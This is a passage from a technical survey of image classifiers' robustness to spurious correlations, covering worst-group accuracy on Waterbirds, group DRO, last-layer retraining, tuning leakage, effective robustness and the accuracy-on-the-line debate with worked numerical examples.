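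| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

In the test set, half of the birds of each type are on land and half are on water, so the rare groups have enough images to score. Sagawa and colleagues then computed

average accuracy = Σ w_g A_g,

where A_g is the accuracy in group g and w_g is that group's share of the training images. The worst-group accuracy is the smallest A_g.

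A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so getting all of them wrong instead of all of them right would lower it by 1.2 points. A rule that used only the background would average 95.0% and score 0% in two of the groups. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for a single pass through the images came close to that rule, with an average of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

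Other papers, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report plain accuracy on the balanced test set. The background-only rule scores 50% on that measure, so average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable.

A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network relies on the background. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a network that defaults to "landbird" in uncertain cases will do badly on them on either background. A tester can separate these explanations by comparing accuracy on each type of bird across the two backgrounds. Reliance on the background makes accuracy lower for waterbirds on land than on water, and lower for landbirds on water than on land. A general bias toward "landbird" lowers both waterbird scores. Forests may also hide birds better than open water does, which a tester can check with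 a network trained on birds with randomly assigned backgrounds.

### How precise a worst-group score is

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent images is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points for a group of 56 images and about 3 points for a group of 642. Sagawa and colleagues published standard errors for the test set, such as 1.9 points at an accuracy of 63.7%, that imply a group of about 640 images.

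Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set too. A set drawn at random from the original training images, a quarter of the size of the remaining training set, would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 75% on those images would have a margin of error of about 23 points. The researchers acknowledge that choosing settings would probably be harder and noisier with such a validation set, which is what most developers would have.

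Taking the minimum also biases the score downwards, because the lowest group score is often low partly by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 75% in all four groups. The lowest of the four scores will average about 69% with 56 test images in each group, and about 73% with 642.

The bias grows with the number of groups. The version of NICO++ that Yang and colleagues use has 60 classes and six contexts, which gives up to 360 groups. Its 17,483 test images therefore average about 49 per group. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90% in every group of that size, its worst-group score would be about 76%. A benchmark with many small groups can thus make a classifier's accuracy look much more uneven than it is.

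A tester can remove this bias by randomly splitting each group's images in half, using one half to find the worst group and the other to score it. The score is less precise because it uses only half the images. Publishing the accuracy and size of every group lets readers judge whether the lowest score stands out.

The margin of error covers only the choice of test images. Training the same network again with a different random start also changes the score, and scores on the rare groups vary most. In *Automated Background Swapping*, five runs of standard training on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 3.3 points in worst-group accuracy and 0.4 points in overall accuracy. A gain of two or three points from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works.

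### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss (a measure of error), this method minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ),

where θ is the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. As training proceeds, it multiplies the weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups with high losses gain weight, and their images then have more influence on the network's parameters. This requires a background label for every training image, though not for the test images.

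Group DRO does not work well by itself on a large network. With default settings, the network fits every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the method has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training after one pass through the images. The table shows percentage accuracy on Waterbirds.

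| Settings | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Strong penalty, adjusted for group size | – | – | 93.7 | 90.5 |

The penalty made standard training much less accurate on the rare group. A network that cannot fit every image keeps its average loss low by fitting the common images and misclassifying the rarest ones. With the strong penalty, standard training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training images, whereas group DRO reached 97.5%.

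The adjustment in the last row adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in that group. Small groups tend to do worse on new images than on training images, and the extra term makes the algorithm give them more weight. With C = 2, the value that worked best on the validation set, the term adds about 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land.

After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for standard training and 91.4% for group DRO. Sampling equally often from every group, a simpler method, reached 88.0%, which is nearly nine-tenths of group DRO's gain over standard training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with standard training to 95.1% with equal sampling and 93.5% with group DRO.

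In all of these tests, the only shortcut was the one that the background labels identified. Sagawa and colleagues tried imperfect labels on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that were not shortcuts, such as eyeglasses. With these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% for standard training. Lipstick is closely associated with gender in these pictures, so this result does not show how the method would perform with a shortcut that nobody had labelled.

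### Retraining the last layer on balanced images

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) proposes deep feature reweighting, a remedy that takes less computation. Like the BREEDS experiments, it starts with a network that has had standard training and retrains only the last layer, but it uses a small set of images in which all the groups are equally common. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.3%, against 91.6% for group DRO and 70.8% for standard training.

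The result also helps to explain why standard training fails. The new last layer can only reweight features from the frozen layers. If those features captured only the background, any last layer would classify waterbirds on land the same way as landbirds on land. Its accuracies on the two groups would add up to 100%, so at least one would be 50% or lower. A worst-group accuracy of 92.3% therefore means that the frozen features already distinguished the birds, and that the original last layer weighted the background too heavily.

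The networks in these comparisons started from ImageNet training, which includes many birds, so some or all of their ability to recognise birds may come from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds. A tester can measure how much the ImageNet training contributed by retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network that has not been trained on Waterbirds.

Deep feature reweighting also needs examples of every combination. *Automated Background Swapping* repeated the Waterbirds experiment without the 240 training images of birds on unusual backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1% for deep feature reweighting, below standard training's 33.4%, and from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO.

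### How tuning can leak the answer

Every training method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. Many researchers choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set labelled by background. A developer with such a set already knows what the shortcut is and has examples that contradict it, so a remedy tuned this way may not work for someone without such a set.

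Among the group DRO versions, the one with the highest average accuracy (97.4%) had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, while the one with the highest worst-group accuracy in the table (90.5%) averaged 93.7%. These are test scores, but a developer who looked only at similar averages on validation images would probably have chosen the first version and lost almost 14 points of worst-group accuracy.

*Automated Background Swapping* provides a rough check because it used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. Group DRO then scored 82.2%, about nine points below the figure Sagawa and colleagues obtained, though other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap. The gap was smaller for deep feature reweighting (90.7% compared with 92.3%), possibly because it uses the group labels directly when it retrains the last layer.

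Even plain validation accuracy can leak information about the background shortcut on Waterbirds. In the standard validation set, half of the birds are on unusual backgrounds, so a setting that reduces reliance on the background also raises plain accuracy. A tester who wants to imitate a developer unaware of the shortcut should hold out a random sample of the training images for validation.

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images and text. They found that choosing settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels, was surprisingly effective. This is plausibly because the rule gives more weight to errors on rare combinations. In a random validation set from Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the images but 5% of the waterbirds, so errors on them lower the accuracy of the waterbird class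 about four times as much as they lower average accuracy. The rule would help less if the classes were equally common and the shortcut failed equally often in each.

### What fair comparisons have found

Researchers who propose a remedy often tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried to remove this advantage with a testbed, DomainBed. It contains nine training methods and seven image datasets, with each dataset divided into "domains" such as photographs and sketches, or camera-trap locations. They held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

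DomainBed has three ways of choosing settings:

- **Training domains.** The developer holds back some images from every training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This works if the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **A domain left out.** The developer trains several networks with the same settings, leaving out a different training domain each time, and averages the accuracies on the domains left out. The separate validation camera in Terra Incognita serves the same purpose.
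- **The test domain.** The developer picks the settings that do best on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark and included it only for comparison, with a limit of 20 looks at the test domain for each method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented standard training matched the best special methods. It also beat the best published averages on four datasets. On PACS, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches, it scored 85.7% compared with 84.5%. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because they used ResNet-50 while most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18. Their own experiments are better evidence because every method had the same network and the same number of attempts.

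DomainBed's results are compatible with the Waterbirds results. Its version of group DRO gives more weight to whole domains, without using information about which combinations of label and background are rare. Only one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, has a shortcut that the designers deliberately changed between domains. DomainBed mostly tests whether a method helps with new styles and places, so success there is weak evidence of how well a method designed for one known shortcut works.

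Yang and colleagues later compared methods including group DRO and deep feature reweighting. They found that current methods improve performance on the worst group for some types of change but not others. Two of their datasets, Living-17 and ImageNet-9, have no labels for the subclasses or backgrounds that change, so methods that need such labels have no information about which shortcuts to correct.

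Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with worse results on other measures, including precision, the share of images given a label that belong to it. Suppose one classifier labels 96% of waterbirds and 1% of landbirds as waterbirds, while another labels 93% of waterbirds and 7% of landbirds that way. With the class sizes of the Waterbirds training set, about 97% of the first classifier's "waterbirds" are correct, compared with 80% of the second's. The second classifier may still have the higher worst-group accuracy if its errors are spread evenly across the two backgrounds. Someone counting waterbirds from the labels would probably prefer the first.

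#### Several changes at once

Jeon and colleagues tested remedies differently in their 2025 study. They chose settings on validation images with the same distribution as the training images, so the tuning used no information about the test images. When they made an attribute such as colour predict the label, only 1% of the training images contradicted the pairing. The test images contained every combination of attributes equally often.

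Special methods raised accuracy only slightly under these conditions. Across five datasets with controlled changes, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch averaged 62.4%, and group DRO raised this to 63.3%. Randomly changing the training images, for example by altering their colours or rotating them, raised it to 71.5%. An ordinary ResNet-18 first trained on ImageNet reached 81.5%. These are averages, so individual groups may have gained more.

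The hardest type of change was a change in how an attribute was paired with the label, and it also had the largest effect when several types occurred together. Methods that helped with one type tended to help with others, even if they were designed for only one. Helping with several types is better evidence that a method is generally useful than a good score on Waterbirds alone.

The advice to use random image changes does not always hold. *Automated Background Swapping* tested a strong set of changes that included colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels. On Waterbirds without the unusual combinations of bird and background, this set lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. The paper suggests that these changes may have made the network rely more on backgrounds. CutMix could do this because a patch of lake with no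 bird in it still contributes to the label "waterbird". A tester should therefore record which image changes a method uses and test them without the rest of the method.

The 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues also did not examine the important case of several shortcuts at the same time, although it did combine different types of change, such as a shortcut in one attribute and unseen values of another.

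### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied images with more than one shortcut in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). In their UrbanCars dataset, networks classify cars as urban or country models, and both the background and an accompanying object usually match the car's type in the training images. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one of these shortcuts could make a network rely more on the other. Their second dataset, ImageNet-W, adds a watermark to ImageNet's test images. Similar watermarks appear on many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons, and networks had learned to use them to recognize cartons.

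The cow and camel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, and that 95% of camels but only 5% of cows wear a harness. As before, the look of a particular cow favours "cow" by 9 to 1, while its background and the presence or absence of a harness each count for 19 to 1 in one direction or the other. If the background and harness are independent within each class, the odds of "cow" for a cow on grass with a harness are

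9 × 19 × (1/19) = 9,

and the best rule answers correctly. Now a developer balances the backgrounds, so that grass and sand no longer predict the label. The odds become

9 × 1 × (1/19) ≈ 0.47,

and the best rule answers "camel". The grass had been cancelling out the misleading harness. Before the change, this rule failed only on cows with both a harness and a sandy background, or 0.25% of all cows. Afterwards it fails on every cow with a harness, or 5%.

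Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the problem if the groups were defined only by label and background. Accuracy on cows on sand is 95% both before and after, because 95% of them have no harness. The tester has to form eight groups from the label, background and harness. In a collection of 500 cows, only about one will be on sand with a harness, so the tester will usually have to make or search for images of the rarest combinations.

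### Remedies from 2026

Most of the newer remedies make better use of image editing. *Automated Background Swapping* presents AutoBackSwap, which needs neither background labels nor training images that contradict the shortcut. People first mark the patches that contain the object in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds). A small network then learns to find the object in the remaining images, and another program fills in the background where the object was removed. The classifier trains on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Xiao and colleagues trained on similar composites for ImageNet-9, but AutoBackSwap automates most of the work.

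On Waterbirds without the unusual combinations, AutoBackSwap had a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 79.1% for the next best method and 33.4% for standard training. On a new set of synthetic vehicle pictures, it reached 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for standard training. On the hardest many-to-many version of Spawrious, however, AutoBackSwap scored 64.3%, lower than the 66.7% scored by an older method that uses exact outlines of every object.

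All these tests had a background shortcut, the kind AutoBackSwap is designed to remove. It cannot remove a shortcut on the object itself. If most camels wear a harness, the program cuts out the harness with the camel and pastes both onto every new background. The harness still predicts the label, and the background is no longer a competing cue. The OCCAM method, which masks out the background before classification, has the same limitation. Waterbirds also suits AutoBackSwap because its test images are composites too, so cut edges do not distinguish the training images from the test images.

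#### Small gains on an old benchmark

Yadav and colleagues used an image generator to place each training object on four new backgrounds. They then trained a network to give the different versions of the same object similar features, and finished with group DRO. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 92.3% for deep feature reweighting, a difference of about one image in a group of about 640. The gap on NICO++ was also tiny (87.4% compared with 87.3%), while the scores varied between runs by nearly four points. On MetaShift, the new method scored 81.7% and the best older one 78.3%, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.6 points over three runs.

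Yadav and colleagues also report that their method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 21.7 points over standard training, which scored 70.8% in their experiments. Standard training scored 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues and 74.9% in *Automated Background Swapping*, so the same final score would be a gain of about 29 points over the first baseline and 18 over the second. All three datasets used by Yadav and colleagues vary the context, as do their generated pictures, and none tests a shortcut on the object.

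In one of the paper's experiments, training on the generated pictures without matching the features of different versions gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%. The generated pictures and group DRO therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the new feature-matching step added about three points.

#### Checking that a remedy works on photographs

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) changed the image networks in CLIP and SigLIP 2, a similar model. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting features. The backgrounds largely cancel out, so the average mainly describes the object. They then trained each network to produce this average for the object on any background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was above 90% even when every training bird was on its usual background.

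Zaazou and Thomas used several good controls. In one, they trained a network on the same composites for the same computing time, but with ordinary class labels. The new method did better, so the extra images cannot explain the whole gain. In another experiment, they replaced the averaged targets with two random ones, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composites like those used in training, but only 11.7% on real photographs. A high score on composites therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will work well on other images.

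The training composites used birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds, so Waterbirds is a fairly easy test for this method. Zaazou and Thomas therefore also tested it on photographs from CounterAnimal and NICO++. For the vehicle tests in NICO++, they left trucks and motorbikes out of the initial training to see whether the benefit carried over to new kinds of vehicle. This is a stronger test of generality than Waterbirds, but the shortcut in all these tests is still the background.

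Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed a method that does not depend on finding the object. They split the training data into several samples, fit a simple classifier to each, and train a final classifier to do well on the worst plausible mixture of their predictions. They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, whose shortcuts are background, gender and colour, and report that it did substantially better than existing methods. The method needs unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used. These images provide information that group DRO and AutoBackSwap do not have, so a fair comparison would give the same images to every method that can use them.

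#### Adding a second shortcut

A tester can check any of these remedies for the Whac-A-Mole effect by adding a coloured tag to images in Waterbirds. In the training images, the tester draws the tag on the bodies of 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, independently of the background. The tester then makes two versions of every test image, one with the tag and one without. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, the tester can measure the tag's effect using the same birds, without dividing the groups further.

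The score to compare is

tag gap = accuracy with the usual tag − accuracy with the unusual tag,

where "usual" means a tag on a waterbird and no tag on a landbird. The tester computes this gap for a network with standard training and for one trained with the remedy, each over several runs. If the remedy shrinks the difference between backgrounds but widens the tag gap, the network has exchanged one shortcut for another. The tester should choose the remedy's settings without using the tag labels, because otherwise the second shortcut is no longer one that the developer had failed to anticipate.

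## Comparing models that differ in ordinary accuracy

A developer testing a remedy can compare it with standard training on the same network. Comparing finished classifiers to choose one is harder, because they differ in design, size and training, and one is usually more accurate on ordinary photographs. If that classifier also scores higher on new backgrounds or new breeds, the reason may be only that it is more accurate in general.

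Suppose that model A scores 90% on ordinary images and 60% on shifted ones, while model B scores 80% and 40%. The simplest measure is the drop:

drop = ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy.

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90% on ordinary images to 60% on shifted ones, while model B's falls from 80% to 40%. A loses 30 points and B loses 40. Relative accuracy (shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy) is 0.67 for A and 0.50 for B. Both measures favour A, but neither accounts for A's higher ordinary accuracy. If these results are typical of models with the same ordinary accuracy as A and B, then neither model does better or worse than expected on the shifted images.

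### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes the starting point into account. The tester first scores a set of baseline models, which have no special robustness training, on both test sets. A line fitted to these scores gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x. Then

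effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better on the shifted images than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

A straight line drawn through plain percentages would sooner or later predict an accuracy above 100% or below zero. Researchers therefore stretch both axes before fitting it. The logit scale replaces an accuracy p with

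logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit scale replaces it with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two scales have similar effects. On the logit scale, for example, a rise from 98% to 99% covers about 18 times the distance of a rise from 50% to 51%.

Suppose the baseline models follow the line

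logit(shifted) = logit(ordinary) − 1.8.

Subtracting 1.8 from the logit divides the odds by e^1.8, or about 6.05. Model A's odds on ordinary images are 9 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 1.49 to 1 on the shifted images, or 59.8% accuracy. Model B's predicted odds fall from 4 to 1 to 0.66 to 1, or 39.8% accuracy. Each model's effective robustness is 0.2 points, so A is the better classifier but does not withstand the change any better than expected.

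The next table follows the same line over a wider range. Every model in it has an effective robustness of exactly zero.

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy on the line | Drop, in points | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.2% | 35.8 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 27.8% | 42.2 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 39.8% | 40.2 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 59.8% | 30.2 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 75.8% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 94.2% | 4.8 | 0.95 |

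As ordinary accuracy rises, the drop grows and then shrinks, while relative accuracy rises throughout. A developer could improve either figure just by training a more accurate network. Relative accuracy also doesn't correct for guessing. In a task with two equally common classes, a fall from 90% to 60% gives a relative accuracy of 0.67, but the classifier goes from 40 percentage points above guessing to 10.

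The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) examines vision transformers trained to imitate other networks. Versions saved later in training tended to have higher relative accuracy (a correlation of 0.978) but lower effective robustness (correlations between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline models). Their shifted accuracy did rise, but by less than the line predicted from their gains in ordinary accuracy. For example, if a model moved from 80% ordinary and 39.8% shifted accuracy to 90% and 55%, its relative accuracy would rise from 0.50 to 0.61, while its effective robustness, measured against the line above, would fall from zero to −4.8 points. This paper uses the name "effective robustness" for the ratio, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

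#### How precise the measure is

Effective robustness is less precise than shifted accuracy, because an error in the ordinary accuracy changes the prediction. Near 90% the line above is steep, and one extra point of ordinary accuracy raises the predicted shifted accuracy by about 2.7 points. Suppose each of A's two scores comes from 2,000 independent images. The standard error is 0.67 points for the ordinary accuracy and 1.10 points for the shifted accuracy, so the standard error of the effective robustness is about

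√((2.7 × 0.67)² + 1.10²) ≈ 2.1 points.

The 95% margin is then about 4 points, even if the tester knows the line exactly. Adding ordinary test images, which are usually cheap to collect, would reduce this margin more than adding the same number of shifted images.

### What the large comparisons found

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, focusing mainly on seven sets of unedited images. For each set, they computed ordinary accuracy on only the classes in that set. They fitted the lines on the logit scale to 78 models trained on ImageNet in ordinary ways. The line explained almost all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set (r² = 1.00 after rounding), 95% on ObjectNet, and 83% on one set of video frames, whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

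Most of the 86 models with some form of robustness training stayed close to the lines. Changing the network design also did not help beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and their advantage was small. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.23. These models predate CLIP, whose effective robustness was far higher.

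Results on artificially altered images, such as blurred or noisy ones, were at best weak predictors of effective robustness on the unedited sets. A classifier's score under added noise is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it performs in new places.

A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Adversarially trained networks were an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test that scores each model on the worst frame within a short stretch of video. But for the ResNet-50 versions, accuracy on those worst frames was 8.5 points lower, on average, than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this second figure relative robustness:

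relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the remedy − shifted accuracy without it.

Relative robustness is the difference between two models' accuracies on the new images, whereas relative accuracy is a ratio for a single model. Suppose a remedy lowers model A's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 75% and its accuracy on the new images from 60% to 50%. The line predicts 33.2% on the new images for a model with 75% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness is now nearly 17 points. But relative robustness is −10 points, and users would get more wrong answers on both kinds of image.

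#### More datasets and weaker lines

*Accuracy on the Line* extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and fitted lines on the probit scale. It reports clear linear trends for ten pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets. The table shows seven of these pairs and splits iWildCam by whether the models were pretrained on ImageNet.

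| Training images | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
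| Satellite pictures | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, ImageNet training first | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's settings, training it for longer or giving it more images moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, but not off it. A developer can therefore expect gains in ordinary accuracy from such changes to carry over to the shifted images.

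The fit is loosest for iWildCam, the only test in the table with new camera locations. Among networks trained from scratch, ordinary accuracy explained only about half of the variation in accuracy at the new locations. Pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch, although on CIFAR-10 and the satellite pictures they followed the same line as the rest. The iWildCam trend was also less regular with a different split of the familiar photographs.

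Camelyon17 is a clearer exception. It contains microscope pictures of lymph tissue, and the classifier must decide whether each picture shows a tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital not represented in the training images. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This spread remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong random changes to the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. The trend also broke down for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, most notably random noise.

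A line that fits a wide range of models closely can still leave visible differences between good ones. With an r² of 0.95, the typical distance from the line is √0.05, or about 22%, of the overall spread in shifted accuracy on the stretched scale. If the baseline models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, they scatter around the line by roughly 2 points, so a new model 2 points above the line would not be unusual.

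The same reasoning helps when a tester wants to explain robustness by a property such as model size. In the CNS-Bench experiments, larger models lost less accuracy as the snow or other change grew stronger. Dünkel and colleagues computed a partial correlation, which measures how model size and accuracy on the changed images vary together after removing what ordinary accuracy predicts about each. They concluded that the larger models' higher ordinary accuracy, rather than their number of parameters, explained the smaller losses.

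### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

The trends above come mostly from new collections, altered images and new places. None of the tests in the table deliberately reverses a shortcut. The cow and camel example shows what can happen when one does. There, the animal-reading rule stays at 90% when the pairing is reversed, while the ground-only rule falls from 95% to 5%. Suppose a classifier follows the ground on a randomly chosen share s of the images and the animal on the rest. Then

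ordinary accuracy = 0.90 + 0.05s,

shifted accuracy = 0.90 − 0.85s.

Raising s from 0 to 0.5 improves ordinary accuracy from 90% to 92.5% but cuts shifted accuracy from 90% to 47.5%. Shifted accuracy falls 17 points for each point gained in ordinary accuracy, so a developer who picks the model with the highest ordinary accuracy gets the one that is least accurate on the shifted images.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs in practice. They started with ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random start. They froze all but the last layer of each and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the images, with ten random starts, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining tended to raise ordinary accuracy slightly and lower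 shifted accuracy.

The range of ordinary accuracies was narrow, so 24,000 more classifiers were made with a method that encourages variety. It trains 24 last layers at once and adds a penalty when they respond to the same features. The new classifiers covered a wider range, which made the downward trend obvious. Weaker classifiers showed an upward trend instead, which suggests that improving ordinary accuracy helped up to a point and then did harm.

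#### How the usual experiment hides the trade-off

A previous study by Wenzel and colleagues had tested many networks on many datasets and reported no trade-off between the two accuracies. Teney and colleagues showed how the study's design could have hidden one. When they plotted only their own standard classifiers retrained for ten passes, with all ten starting networks on one plot, the downward trends disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had found on some datasets.

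This happened because fixing the number of passes removed the variation that produced the trend, and pooling starting networks with different overall levels hid what was left. Selecting models by ordinary accuracy has a similar effect. If researchers train each network until its ordinary accuracy peaks and discard the earlier versions, the versions with the best shifted accuracy may be missing from the plot.

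Teney and colleagues also found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, they recorded ordinary and shifted accuracy after every pass through the training data, for several training methods with ten random starts each. The two accuracies peaked at clearly different stages of training. The same conflict appeared between methods. This is good evidence that the trade-off occurs with well-known methods and does not depend on the variety penalty, although the designers of Waterbirds deliberately built a shortcut into it.

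The line can fall even when the models do not rely on a recognisable shortcut. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together be enough to turn the correlation negative. A plausible explanation is that a network fits the noisy examples by using irrelevant details, which do little damage until those details change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* also proves a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions, and reports that larger training sets do not remove the problem and may make it worse.

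### Can a test with a rising line detect shortcuts?

The models with the highest ordinary accuracy often do best on shifted tests too, and carefully tuned standard training matched special methods in the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Both results are surprising if reliance on shortcuts harms shifted accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute them to the tests. They argue that most popular benchmarks do not change the shortcuts in a way that hurts the models using them, so the benchmarks cannot reveal which models are free of shortcuts.

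Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) calls a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training images still does well on the shifted ones. On a well-specified benchmark, using the shortcuts must lower that model's score. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a benchmark to be well-specified, and report that the rising line between ordinary and shifted accuracy disappears when those conditions hold.

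The cow example gives a simple version. Let r be the accuracy of the animal-reading rule, p the accuracy of the ground-only rule on ordinary images, and q its accuracy on shifted ones. For a classifier that follows the ground on a share s of the images,

ordinary accuracy = r + s(p − r),

shifted accuracy = r + s(q − r).

Relying more on the ground raises ordinary accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy only if p > r > q, so q must be below r, not just below p. If 93% of the animals in the shifted test stand on their usual ground, q is 0.93, which is below p (0.95) but above r (0.90). A classifier that relies more on the ground will then score higher on both tests, so the shifted test will favor the shortcut instead of exposing it.

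Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading datasets, which Stanford HAI identifies as the DomainBed and WILDS collections, and found that most still show the rising line. The argument fits the other evidence fairly well, since the trade-off was clear on Waterbirds, where the shifted images break the link between bird and background.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) suggests a different reason why ordinary methods do well in vision research: for many vision datasets, a single classifier can perform well in every setting. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier that recognises the bird would also work in every Waterbirds group, yet standard training does badly there. Training may not find such a classifier even when one exists, so it still matters whether the test penalises classifiers that work only in some settings.

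#### Where the argument needs care

A rising line is weaker evidence against a benchmark than it may seem, because the line also depends on which models are tested. Suppose every classifier classifies half of the images by the ground, and the classifiers differ only in how well they recognise animals, with r between 0.60 and 0.95. Ordinary accuracy then runs from 77.5% to 95%, and shifted accuracy, measured with the pairing reversed, runs from 32.5% to 50%. The points form a perfect rising line, even though the test meets the condition above and every model loses 45 points. The line would fall only if the models also differed enough in how much they rely on the ground.

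The absence of a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and test accuracy does not prove that the test is good. The wide scatter on Camelyon17 shows that something besides ordinary accuracy affects the results, but does not identify it. Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy data can produce a falling line, where models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the test.

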